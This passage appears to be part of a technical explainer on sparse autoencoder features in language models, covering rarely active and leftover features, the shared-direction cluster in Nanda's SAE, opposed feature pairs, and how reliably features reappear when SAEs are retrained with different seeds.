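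Ayonrinde hypothesizes that many revived features remain underused. He extends the auxiliary loss to dying features and proposes Feature Choice, an SAE design that can't have dead features. Each feature has a quota of tokens per batch and fires on those for which it scores highest. His results table lists 0% dead features for dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million features, but the largest dictionary in the experiments he describes has 24,576, which is 32 times the width of GPT-2 small's activations.

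The quota forces a feature to fire whether or not its concept is present. Ayonrinde's batches contain 1,536 tokens. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens, about 99.8% of such batches don't contain it, and a feature that has to fire in every batch will fire on something else in those. The rule therefore discourages features that detect only a very rare concept. Ayonrinde's results do provide some evidence that unequal frequencies are useful, however. Quotas that follow a Zipf curve recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas for all features.

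## Evidence from the directions of the features

If a rarely active feature is a variant of a common one, the two should have similar directions. In 2023, researchers found a large group of rarely active features whose encoder directions were almost identical but whose decoder directions were unrelated. The likely reason for this mismatch affects how far we can rely on cosine similarity to identify variants.

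### The very-low-frequency cluster

Bricken and colleagues' histogram of feature frequencies has two humps. The rarely active features form the lower-frequency hump, which they called the "ultralow density cluster". In the dictionary they studied most closely, 292 of the 4,096 features fired on fewer than one in a million examples, and another 168 never fired. The cluster was small in that dictionary, but it included most features in their very wide dictionaries. They could interpret almost none of the features in the cluster and almost all of the more active ones, although they describe this as an anecdotal impression.

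In wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two humps overlapped, so frequency alone could not separate them. Bricken and colleagues therefore also plotted each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions, $w_i \cdot v_i$. If an input contains the decoder direction with strength $a$, that part of the input adds $a\,(w_i \cdot v_i)$ to the feature's score. The feature reconstructs that part correctly only if its activation is about $a$, so when the bias is small, the dot product has to be close to 1. In the plotted run, the more active features had dot products near 1, while those of the rarely active cluster ranged widely on both sides of 0. The vector that a cluster feature adds to the reconstruction therefore has little to do with what makes it fire.

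Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Bricken and colleagues had invited to comment, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 2,048 neurons of another one-layer language model (*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, 2023). About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare features, 97.5% had encoder directions whose cosine similarity to the group's average direction was above 0.95, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. The cosine similarity between random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.022.

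The features also fired together. Nanda found an input that activated 95% of the 9,800 features at once. If they fired independently, each on fewer than one token in 10,000, a token would activate fewer than one of them on average.

He trained a second SAE from another random seed and found a similar cluster. The average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. But the decoder directions within the cluster varied widely, and no single direction explained much of their variance.

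Nanda could not work out what the shared encoder direction represented. The inputs that activated it most had no clear pattern, and small edits that seemed irrelevant to the text's meaning reduced the activation. The direction was not concentrated on a few neurons, and it was unrelated to the layer's average activation, the main directions in which activations vary, and unusually large activations.

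Removing the cluster lowered Nanda's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. The score measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. Setting the activations to zero scores 0%, and keeping the original activations scores 100%.

This is only moderate evidence that the cluster features are useless, because features this rare could not add much to an average over all tokens even if they worked well. The score also leaves out part of what they add to the reconstruction. The layer projects its 2,048 neuron activations down to 512 dimensions, so about three quarters of the squared length of a random decoder direction can't affect the model's predictions.

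Nanda's training procedure also made it harder for features representing rare concepts to form. Every 120 million tokens, he reset every feature that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000 to new random weights. A feature for something that occurs once in a million tokens would have had about 120 firings to learn from before he reset it. He acknowledged that this prevented the SAE from learning truly rare features. His results therefore don't show that a dictionary trained without these resets would lack such features. Even in his dictionary, about 250 of the features below the cutoff did not closely match the shared direction, and some of those could be variants of common features or detectors of narrow concepts.

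### Competing readings of the shared direction

One reader of Nanda's post suggested that the cluster features were on their way to becoming dead. Since updates dwindle as a feature fires less, it could remain very rare for a long time before it stopped firing altogether. For a useless feature, the best encoder direction is the one that makes it fire as little as possible. With the bias and the length of $w$ held fixed, that direction minimises

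$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\right]$$

Geometrically, the solution is a plane with nearly all activations on one side. The minimisation problem is the same for every useless feature, so their encoder directions should converge. The few inputs on the other side need not have anything in common, which would explain why Nanda found no pattern. The decoder directions need not converge, because their updates depend on what the reconstruction misses when each feature fires.

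This reading could also explain the result of an experiment in which Nanda tried to get rid of the cluster. He trained a new SAE, keeping its weights at right angles to the shared direction throughout, but a new cluster formed around a different direction. If several planes have almost all the data on one side, ruling out one would leave the others available.

If the features are dying, their frequencies should keep falling. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of the cluster. But late in Nanda's run, at around 1.6 billion tokens, the frequencies began to rise, and by 2 billion most of the cluster features fired on between one token in 32,000 and one in 10,000. His resets make this hard to interpret, because features stopped being candidates for a reset once they fired on more than one token in 100,000. The reader proposed exempting a random subset of rare features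 from the resets and tracking how often they fired.

Nanda suggested that the features might share a direction but have different biases. If $u$ is the shared direction, a feature fires when

$$u \cdot x > -\frac{b_i}{\|w_i\|}$$

The features would then apply different thresholds to the same number. An input that activates one feature would also activate every feature with a lower threshold, so an extreme input could activate nearly the whole cluster.

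Different thresholds don't explain why the SAE would need so many features. Another reader pointed out that features firing on the same inputs need only one decoder direction between them. Suppose 9,300 features fire together with strength $f$ and have random decoder directions of length 1. Their contributions sum to a vector of length about $\sqrt{9{,}300}\,f$, or $96f$, but the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of $9{,}300f$. A single feature could add the same vector with about 1% of the penalty.

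The features' inputs also probably don't overlap completely. If they did, the whole cluster would fire on at most one token in 10,000. Removing it could then lower the average score by one percentage point only if it harmed prediction on those tokens by about 100 times the layer's average contribution. More likely, the features fire on partly different inputs, or rounding exaggerates the drop. A cosine of 0.95 allows for different inputs, because the encoder still has a component perpendicular to the shared direction, with 31% of the encoder's length.

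Nanda also considered whether the cluster reflects a real property of the language model. He found the similarity across seeds the strangest of his results and thought it meant that the direction could not be just an artifact of training. But he trained both SAEs on the same language model with the same procedure. The similarity rules out an accident of the SAE's initial weights as the explanation, but not a training process that drives useless features towards the same solution.

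### Anthropic's explanation

In Anthropic's February 2024 research note, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan proposed a more specific origin for the direction. A few of the language model's neurons are weakly active over the whole dataset. The cluster features have almost all of their encoder weight on these neurons. More active features have similar weights on them, but also large weights on other neurons.

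The explanation depends on the encoder's offset $b_d$. After the encoder subtracts it, a weakly active neuron has nearly the same nonzero value on every input. If $c_j$ is that value for neuron $j$, the feature's score is approximately

$$\left(b_i + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{weak}} w_{ij}c_j\right) + \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{weak}} w_{ij}(x_j - b_{d,j})$$

The part in brackets barely changes between inputs, so it works like a bias. A weight with the opposite sign to $c_j$ lowers this bias and makes the feature fire less often.

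The gradient-descent updates derived earlier show how features could come to share these weights. Each firing of a feature with a useless decoder direction lowers its bias by $\eta g$ on average, where $g = 2f_i + \lambda$. Its weight on each weakly active neuron changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta g\,c_j$$

These changes have the same sign at every firing, so they accumulate. They also move every such feature's weights along the same vector, $-c$. Together, they lower the effective bias by $\eta g\left(1 + \sum_j c_j^2\right)$, compared with $\eta g$ from the ordinary bias alone. On the other neurons, the updates tend to shrink the weights that made the feature fire. If this continues long enough, $-c$ makes up most of the encoder direction.

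The note's hypothesis that these features never learned a useful decoder direction fits both the scattered decoder directions and the small effect of removing the cluster. The weakly active neurons may also explain why the encoder direction recurred in Nanda's second SAE. Which neurons are weakly active depends on the language model and the text, and both were the same in the two runs. The direction can therefore reflect a real property of the language model without representing any concept.

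The explanation also fits two observations from the discussion of Nanda's post. The reader who proposed that the features were dying found that the cluster in Nanda's SAE did not have more negative biases than the other features, whereas the cluster in the run that Bricken and colleagues plotted did. If the encoder weights already supply a negative bias, $b_i$ need not be very negative. Nanda later trained SAEs on a two-layer model, using the layer's output instead of its individual neurons, and found few very-low-frequency features. Each coordinate of that output mixes many neurons, so a weakly active neuron does not have its own coordinate. The language model was also different, so the switch from neurons to the layer's output may not be the reason.

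Some of Nanda's other findings fit only with extra assumptions. A direction made up of a "small number" of neurons should be fairly concentrated, but Nanda reported that his was not sparse. Both can be true if the number is, for example, 100 or 200 out of 2,048, but the note doesn't give it. He also found no relation between the direction and the layer's average activation, possibly because strongly active neurons dominate the average while the direction lies mainly along weakly active ones. When an input activates 95% of the cluster, those neurons may have unusual values that counteract the negative bias of many features at once.

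The new cluster that formed when Nanda ruled out the original direction is harder to explain. Useless features would still lower the loss by firing less, but they would need a different combination of weights, which the argument about planes predicts may exist. The note doesn't address this experiment.

The note also does not explain why the frequencies rose late in Nanda's run. A change in the offset $b_d$ may have caused the rise. All features share this offset, so a change would alter every $c_j$ and could raise the scores of the whole cluster together. Tracking the offset alongside the frequencies would test this.

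Anthropic's preliminary note states that experiments on larger models confirmed some implications of the explanation, but it contains no measurements. Nanda's language model also used the GELU activation function, while the model that Bricken and colleagues studied used ReLU, so the weakly active neurons in Nanda's model may behave somewhat differently. Setting a cluster feature's weights on those neurons to zero and adding the neurons' usual contribution, $\sum_j w_{ij}c_j$, to the feature's bias would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the feature should fire about as often as before.

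The main conclusion about rare features doesn't depend on every part of this mechanism being right. The encoder directions all suppress firing, the dot products are around zero, and the decoder directions are unrelated. Together, these findings are strong evidence that most features in Nanda's cluster are left over from training.

### Comparing both directions

A variant of a feature has to make a similar contribution, so its decoder direction has to be similar too. The features in Nanda's cluster don't meet this condition, even though their encoder directions are close. A reader of his post measured the decoder directions of the more active features in the same SAE. Their cosines had a variance of 0.002, about four times what random directions would give. Anthropic described the cluster's decoder directions as indistinguishable from random, so these directions appear to be less alike than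 those of the more active features.

| | Similar decoder directions | Unrelated decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar encoder directions** | Variant, or a duplicate if both are nearly identical | Shared suppression, as in Nanda's cluster |
| **Unrelated encoder directions** | Possible variant that fires in a different context | Separate concepts or leftovers |

Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features that show what a variant can look like. One fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The features have similar decoder directions but less similar encoder directions. All three make plausible base64 tokens more likely to come next, which would explain the similar decoder directions.

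Two variants can need very different encoder directions even when their decoder directions are close. In the earlier example of $u + \delta$ and $u - \delta$, the best decoder directions have a cosine of 0.83 when $\delta$ has length 0.3. Without biases, the encoder direction for $u + \delta$ must be at least 90 degrees from $u - \delta$ so that the feature does not fire in the wrong context, and vice versa. The two encoder directions then have a cosine of −0.83 or lower in the plane of $u$ and $\delta$. They can be closer if the biases are negative, or if the variants may fire together. A strict cutoff on encoder similarity would therefore miss some variants.

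For this reason, a high cosine between decoder directions is better evidence of a variant than a high cosine between encoder directions. The rare feature's own encoder and decoder directions should also be related, since otherwise its decoder direction may resemble another feature's by accident. They don't have to be identical. In Nanda's SAE, features outside the cluster had a median cosine of only 0.5 between their encoder and decoder directions.

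Matches between features are usually closer when the encoder and decoder directions give the same match. EleutherAI, a research organisation, paired the features of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 where both methods gave the same partner and 0.33 where they gave different ones.

Even when a rare feature closely matches a common one in both directions, the part that differs could be either a contextual correction or a rare concept. Researchers have to look at the inputs that activate the rare feature to tell which it is.

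### Opposed pairs

Some pairs of features point in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues examined the most active features of several SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and often found such pairs among the top ten, with a decoder cosine close to −1. A feature that responds to the first token of a text and fires on about 30% of tokens always seemed to have an opposite, as did a feature for repetitive text that fires on about 20%. The less active feature in each pair appeared uninterpretable.

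Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs result from a failure of optimisation, with the less active feature cancelling unwanted activations of the other. If the two decoder directions are $v$ and $-v$, their combined contribution is

$$f_1 v + f_2(-v) = (f_1 - f_2)\,v$$

The first-token feature usually has an activation of about 14.7 on the first token, but it also fires much more weakly on later tokens, probably because of interference. A partner that fires on those later tokens with the same strength would cancel this error. On this reading, the partner corrects the more active feature and represents no concept of its own.

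One feature can cancel the other only if both fire on the same input, and whether they do depends on their encoder directions. Gao and colleagues reported only the decoder cosine. In their TopK design, the encoder has no bias apart from the offset subtracted from the input, so if the encoder directions were exactly opposite, one score would be negative whenever the other was positive, and the two features could never fire together.

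Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compared both directions. They studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, and gave each feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(v_i, v_j)\right]$$

A score near 1 requires both cosines to be close to −1 or both to be close to 1. The researchers found no nearly identical pairs, so the high scores came from pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both SAE designs they tested.

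When both directions are opposed, the pair can represent the two ends of one scale. SAE activations can't be negative, so a quantity that varies above and below a central value needs one feature for each side. In one pair, the active feature often switched when the subject of the text changed. The combined activation of another pair closely tracked the uncertainty of the language model's next-token predictions.

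Sun and colleagues also tested whether these very active features were artifacts of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the features from the language model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer very active features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of less active features did not have this effect. This is evidence that the directions reflect something in the language model, and it makes it less likely that opposed pairs are generally optimisation failures.

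Some partners may still cancel unwanted activations, as Gao and colleagues proposed. Two features whose encoder directions are only approximately opposite can both respond to the same input, and a positive bias makes this easier. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the very active features, and their experiments don't show what the partners that Gao and colleagues could not interpret do.

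Opposed pairs are therefore a possible kind of variant, but the known examples are among the most active features in their dictionaries, so we can infer little from them about how often a rare feature corrects a common one. In the SAEs that Sun and colleagues examined, less active features tended to have lower scores, which suggests that close opposites are less common among them. Low scores don't rule out other variants, because two features for $u + \delta$ and $u - \delta$ can have similar decoder directions and very different encoder directions. A search for variants of a rare feature should therefore include strongly negative decoder cosines as well as positive ones, and then check whether the two features fire on the same inputs.

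## Evidence from retraining with another random seed

Comparing directions within one dictionary can't show whether a rare feature's direction comes from the language model or from the SAE's random initial weights. To test this, researchers train a second SAE on the same activations with the same settings but a different random seed, which gives it different initial weights. A feature with no close counterpart in the second dictionary is called an orphan.

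If a direction returns when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed, it was not an accident of the starting weights, but it may still not represent a concept. For example, the encoder direction shared by the features in Nanda's very-low-frequency cluster returned with a new seed, probably because both runs pushed useless features towards the same solution.

### How to find a feature's counterpart

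The features of an SAE have no fixed order. Shuffling them changes nothing about the reconstruction, so the 17th feature of one dictionary has no special relation to the 17th feature of another. Researchers therefore match features by direction. The simplest measure is maximum cosine similarity, the highest cosine between a feature's decoder direction $v_i$ and any of the $M$ decoder directions $v'_j$ in the other dictionary:

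$$\text{MCS}_i = \max_{1 \le j \le M} \cos(v_i, v'_j)$$

Several features can have the same best match under this rule. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, $\sum_i \cos(v_i, v'_{\pi(i)})$.

The choice of matching method matters for variants. Suppose one dictionary has a common feature and a variant with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, while the other dictionary has only the common feature. Maximum cosine similarity matches both features to that common feature, but one-to-one matching pairs only one of them with it and pairs the other with whichever feature is left.

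To find the maximum cosine similarity expected by chance, we can treat the cosine between two random directions as roughly normal, with the standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ derived earlier. The chance that it exceeds $t$ is then roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $M$ random directions, about $Me^{-dt^2/2}$ would exceed $t$. Setting this number to 1 gives the approximate chance level:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}}$$

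The formula gives values that are slightly too high because $e^{-dt^2/2}$ overstates the tail of the normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the median that the full distribution implies.

| Dimensions ($d$) | Features in the other dictionary ($M$) | $\sqrt{2 \ln M/d}$ | Median of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
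| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A maximum cosine of 0.3 is close to what an unrelated feature would reach by chance with 128 dimensions and 8,192 candidates. With 4,096 dimensions and the same number of candidates, 0.3 is about five times the chance level.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that two dictionaries agree more than chance would predict. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in SAEs trained with little compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Orphans from short training runs may therefore provide little evidence about the language model.

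### Two peaks in an early comparison

In 2023, Robert Huben's *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* compared six dictionaries trained on a 128-neuron layer of a very small language model. The dictionaries had different starting weights and ranged in size from 256 to 8,192 features. When Huben scored the 1,024-feature dictionary against the 8,192-feature one, the maximum cosine similarities had two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3.

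He then repeated the comparison with random vectors in place of the learned directions. Below 0.5, the two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution. They differed by less than twice as much as random sets differed from each other. The features in the lower peak therefore appear unrelated to anything in the larger dictionary.

Features tended to get similar scores against two different larger dictionaries, whether those scores were near 0.3 or near 1, so the low-scoring features' failure to match was not due to chance in a single comparison.

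Huben suggested that the unmatched features might be dead, might account for noise, or might be meaningful but absent from the larger dictionary. He had no evidence to choose between these explanations. But his result makes it unlikely that many of the features were close variants of common ones. If a common feature reappears in the larger dictionary, a variant with a cosine of 0.8 to it should score about 0.8 or higher, because the variant's best match would be at least as close as the common feature.

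More than 90% of the features in the smallest dictionary had a close match, compared with fewer than 25% of those in the dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched features rose with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster. Huben did not report how often the features fired, so we can't tell whether the unmatched ones were rare.

### Orphans in larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched features between the SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner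 both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share depends somewhat on how strict the definition is, but EleutherAI counted more than 30% of features as different even under a looser rule that only requires the two matchings to agree.

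The orphans on Pythia-160M were more similar to their partners than Huben's unmatched features were to theirs. Features whose two matchings disagree had the average cosine of 0.33 given earlier, which is about twice the chance level for this dictionary. Some of these orphans may share part of their direction with a feature in the other SAE, but the average could also be raised if activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

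Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the features in a dictionary (some 11,500) had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a power law fitted the decline significantly better with a constant added. The constant would mean that some features have no counterpart no matter how many SAEs one trains, but nine SAEs are few for such an extrapolation.

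Many orphans nevertheless seem to track something recognisable. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a much larger language model, explain each feature from examples of its activations, then use the explanation to predict which of 200 text sequences would activate the feature. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Features found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also scored well.

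One orphan, whose partner had a cosine of 0.10, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a score of 0.87. Another, whose partner had a cosine of 0.27, responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text and had a score of 0.91. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for their high scores and their partners' low ones, so the examples show that interpretable orphans exist but not how common they are.

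Some other orphans may have no function. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same criteria for shared features, but first removes every feature whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. This filter would remove most leftover features like those in Nanda's cluster. Without it, they would count as orphans alongside features that do represent something.

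### Do rare features return less often?

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each feature of one SAE fired over 10 million tokens and compared this with how many of eight other SAEs had a counterpart to it. The features that fired least often had no counterpart in any of them, and the ones that fired most often had one in all eight. Between these extremes, however, many features with no counterpart fired more often than features with a counterpart in every SAE. Overall, frequency tended to fall as average similarity rose. The later version of the paper (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes the relationship as non-monotonic.

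The two findings are compatible because few features fired rarely, according to Paulo and Belrose. About 11,500 features had no counterpart, so most of these orphans can't have been among the rarest. Even a feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about 8,000 times during training on 8 billion tokens, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain why most orphans are missing from eight other dictionaries. The 42% and 35% figures therefore mostly describe features of ordinary frequency.

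In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured similarity separately for very rare features. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens, again using Pythia-160M. They paired the features of two runs one to one by their decoder directions and measured similarity by the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions count as similar.

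| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity to partner | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The rarest features reappear least reliably, but their average similarity of 0.51 is more than three times the chance level of about 0.15. Since no cosine can exceed 1, an average of 0.51 requires at least 30% of these features to have a partner with a similarity above 0.3. At the frequencies in the first row, a feature would fire between 50 and 1,200 times over the training run. So even with few updates, some very rare features learn a direction that depends on the data and not only on the starting weights.

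The group contains only 127 features, less than 1% of those in the table. Its large standard deviation suggests that some of its features return and others don't. The averages can't show which of the returning features are variants and which represent narrow concepts.

Song and colleagues' similarity score, averaged over all features, was 0.80, which is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% share. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total for the average but nothing to the share above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest similarity, and their dictionary was half as wide.

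Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. In Song and colleagues' results, the standard SAE had a long tail of rare features with low similarity, which lowered its average similarity. The share of rare features that do not reappear therefore probably depends on how the SAE was trained, in particular on how many leftovers it contains.

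Features with similar directions usually have similar meanings. Song and colleagues generated an explanation for each feature in a pair and had a language model rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines between 0.07 and 0.11, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58, with 20 pairs sampled for each range. Two matched features can still have different effects when a researcher removes them from the activation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the number of matched pairs with a high cosine and the number that pass a test of their effect on the output.

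### Unstable features and the space they share

With nine SAEs, researchers can only roughly estimate how likely a given feature is to reappear when an SAE is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. They used activations from one layer of GPT-2 on a billion tokens, with the data in the same order every time. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a similar decoder vector, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

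On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. About 52% were "stable", returning in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", returning in at most 5%.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But 0.18% is about one token in 550, so few unstable features can be rare enough to fire only once in 100,000 or a million tokens, unless a small number of very active ones raise the average. The results support a link between low frequency and instability, but they are only indirect evidence about the rarest features.

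The automatically generated explanations also differed, with those for unstable features mostly describing spelling and other surface properties of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. One unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tor" and another to words starting with "wr". One stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar constructions, and another to words about peace and calmness. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

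Switching off a set of stable features worsened both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Stable features fired only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the difference in frequency does not explain the result.

Although the individual directions did not return, the region they occupied did. To measure how widely a set of directions spreads, Gerasimov and colleagues used the effective rank,

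$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all of them. If the directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the effective rank is $m$. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. The effective rank of the unstable features was between about 450 and 500, compared with about 620 for stable features in sets of the same size. The main directions of the space that unstable features spanned in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs well.

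This overlap alone is modest evidence, because a random direction in 768 dimensions would on average have 59% of its squared length inside the 450-dimensional space. A second test is more convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. The classifier worked nearly as well there, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of around 0.7. If 10% of features are unstable, labelling every feature as unstable would score 0.18.

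A simple example shows how a space can return when none of its features do. Suppose one SAE has four features along perpendicular directions $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$. Another SAE could cover the same space with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1-e_2+e_3-e_4), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4)$$

These directions are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1, but each has a cosine of only 0.5 with any of the originals. Under a cutoff of 0.7, all four features would count as orphans. Sparsity favours the original features if most activations lie along one of the $e_i$, because each activation then needs one active feature instead of four. If the activations have no such preferred directions, the starting weights can determine which set the SAE learns.

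Gerasimov and colleagues produced this behaviour in artificial data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in nearly every SAE. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the space they spanned was similar across seeds. The experiment shows that crowding many directions into few dimensions is enough to cause instability, but it does not show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause.

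### What this means for variants

If a rare feature has a cosine of 0.9 to a common one, and the common one reappears in another SAE, the rare feature would pass a test based on maximum cosine similarity, even if no feature in the second SAE fires in the same narrow context. The unstable features of Gerasimov and colleagues are therefore unlikely to be close variants of stable ones. The classifier's success is further evidence of this, since a variant with nearly the same direction as a stable feature should be hard to separate from it.

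The cutoff of 0.7 is convenient for this question. At that cosine, 49% of a feature's squared length lies along the matched direction, so an unmatched feature shares less than half of its squared length with any single feature of the other dictionary. But a variant of a common feature could fall on either side of the cutoff. If the variant has a cosine of 0.8 to the common feature, and the common feature has a cosine of 0.89 to its counterpart in the other dictionary, the variant would typically have a cosine of about 0.71 to that counterpart, and a small difference could put it below 0.7.

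One-to-one matching could turn many variants into orphans by giving their common partner to another feature, but this seems to happen rarely. When Gerasimov and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm instead, the set of matched features overlapped by 98%. Paulo and Belrose also found essentially the same share of matched features with either method. However, their orphans may include more variants, because they required matched features to have similar encoder directions, which can differ greatly between two variants of the same concept.

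The recurring space does suggest that unstable features may be variants of one another, each a different mixture of the same underlying directions. The explanations fit this reading. For example, one unstable feature responded to words starting with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters, which looks like one of many possible ways to group spelling patterns. Retraining the SAE might group the same patterns differently.

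Because the space recurs, it is also less likely that most unstable features are leftovers with random decoder directions, which would spread over all 768 dimensions. But each time a useless feature fires, its decoder direction moves slightly towards the residual. If the residuals of different SAEs lie in the same region, leftovers could gradually collect there too. The interpretable explanations are evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high explanation scores even for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, where few features returned.

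For a rare feature that resembles a common one, it would be more informative to compare the parts in which they differ. If $v$ is the rare feature's decoder direction and $c$ the common one's, the remainder is

$$v - (v \cdot c)\,c$$

A researcher could look for the common feature's counterpart in the second SAE, compute the same remainder for features near it, and check whether any remainder matches the original. If one does, and its feature fires on the same inputs as the original variant, the second SAE has learned the variant too; otherwise, it has learned only the common direction.

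### Are orphans drawn from a larger pool of concepts?

Because some orphans are interpretable, Paulo and Belrose inferred that a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. On this view, the language model represents more concepts than one dictionary can hold, and each SAE learns a different selection. An orphan would then be a real concept that the other SAEs happened not to learn.

In the simplest version, every feature has the same chance of being selected. If each of the 32,768 features has a 42% chance of returning in any other SAE, the pool contains about 78,000 features. The chance that a given feature is missing from all eight other SAEs is then

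$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. Paulo and Belrose found 35%. A pool from which every SAE selects independently and evenly is therefore ruled out.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues show that features in GPT-2 also differ in how likely they are to return. About 62% of features returned in either 4 or fewer of the 95 SAEs or in 91 or more. If every feature had a 75% chance of returning, almost none would fall in those ranges, because the number of SAEs in which a feature returned would average 71, with a standard deviation of 4.

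An uneven pool remains possible. Suppose a share $s$ of the features on Pythia-160M always return, while each of the others returns with probability $q$. Both results of Paulo and Belrose then follow if

$$s + (1-s)\,q = 0.42, \qquad (1-s)(1-q)^8 = 0.35$$

which gives $s \approx 0.38$ and $q \approx 0.07$. Each SAE would contain about 12,300 features that always return and about 20,400 selected from a pool of roughly 290,000. Two groups are a simplification, but the example shows that the 35% figure is compatible with a very large number of additional concepts.

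Artificial data from Song and colleagues show how such a selection could arise. They trained SAEs with 80 features on data containing 800 true directions. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.75 to true directions, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.60. When groups of directions differed in frequency, the more common groups received a disproportionate share of the features. The number of features per group grew roughly as frequency to the power of 1.34, so a group half as common as another received about 40% as many. Whether an SAE learns a concept would thus be most likely to depend on chance when the concept is rare, as the pool hypothesis requires.

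But having too many features can also reduce agreement. With 160 features for 80 true directions, similarity to the true directions was 0.95, while similarity between runs was 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice between several learned features that match the same true direction about equally well. In this case, the orphans are near-copies of existing features, and the pool contains no missing concepts.

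More training does not distinguish these possibilities. In the main setting on GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at around 8% by 10 billion tokens. Both possibilities are consistent with this, since a dictionary too small for all the concepts would still have to leave some out, and an SAE that can divide the same space in many equally good ways would still have to settle on one of them.

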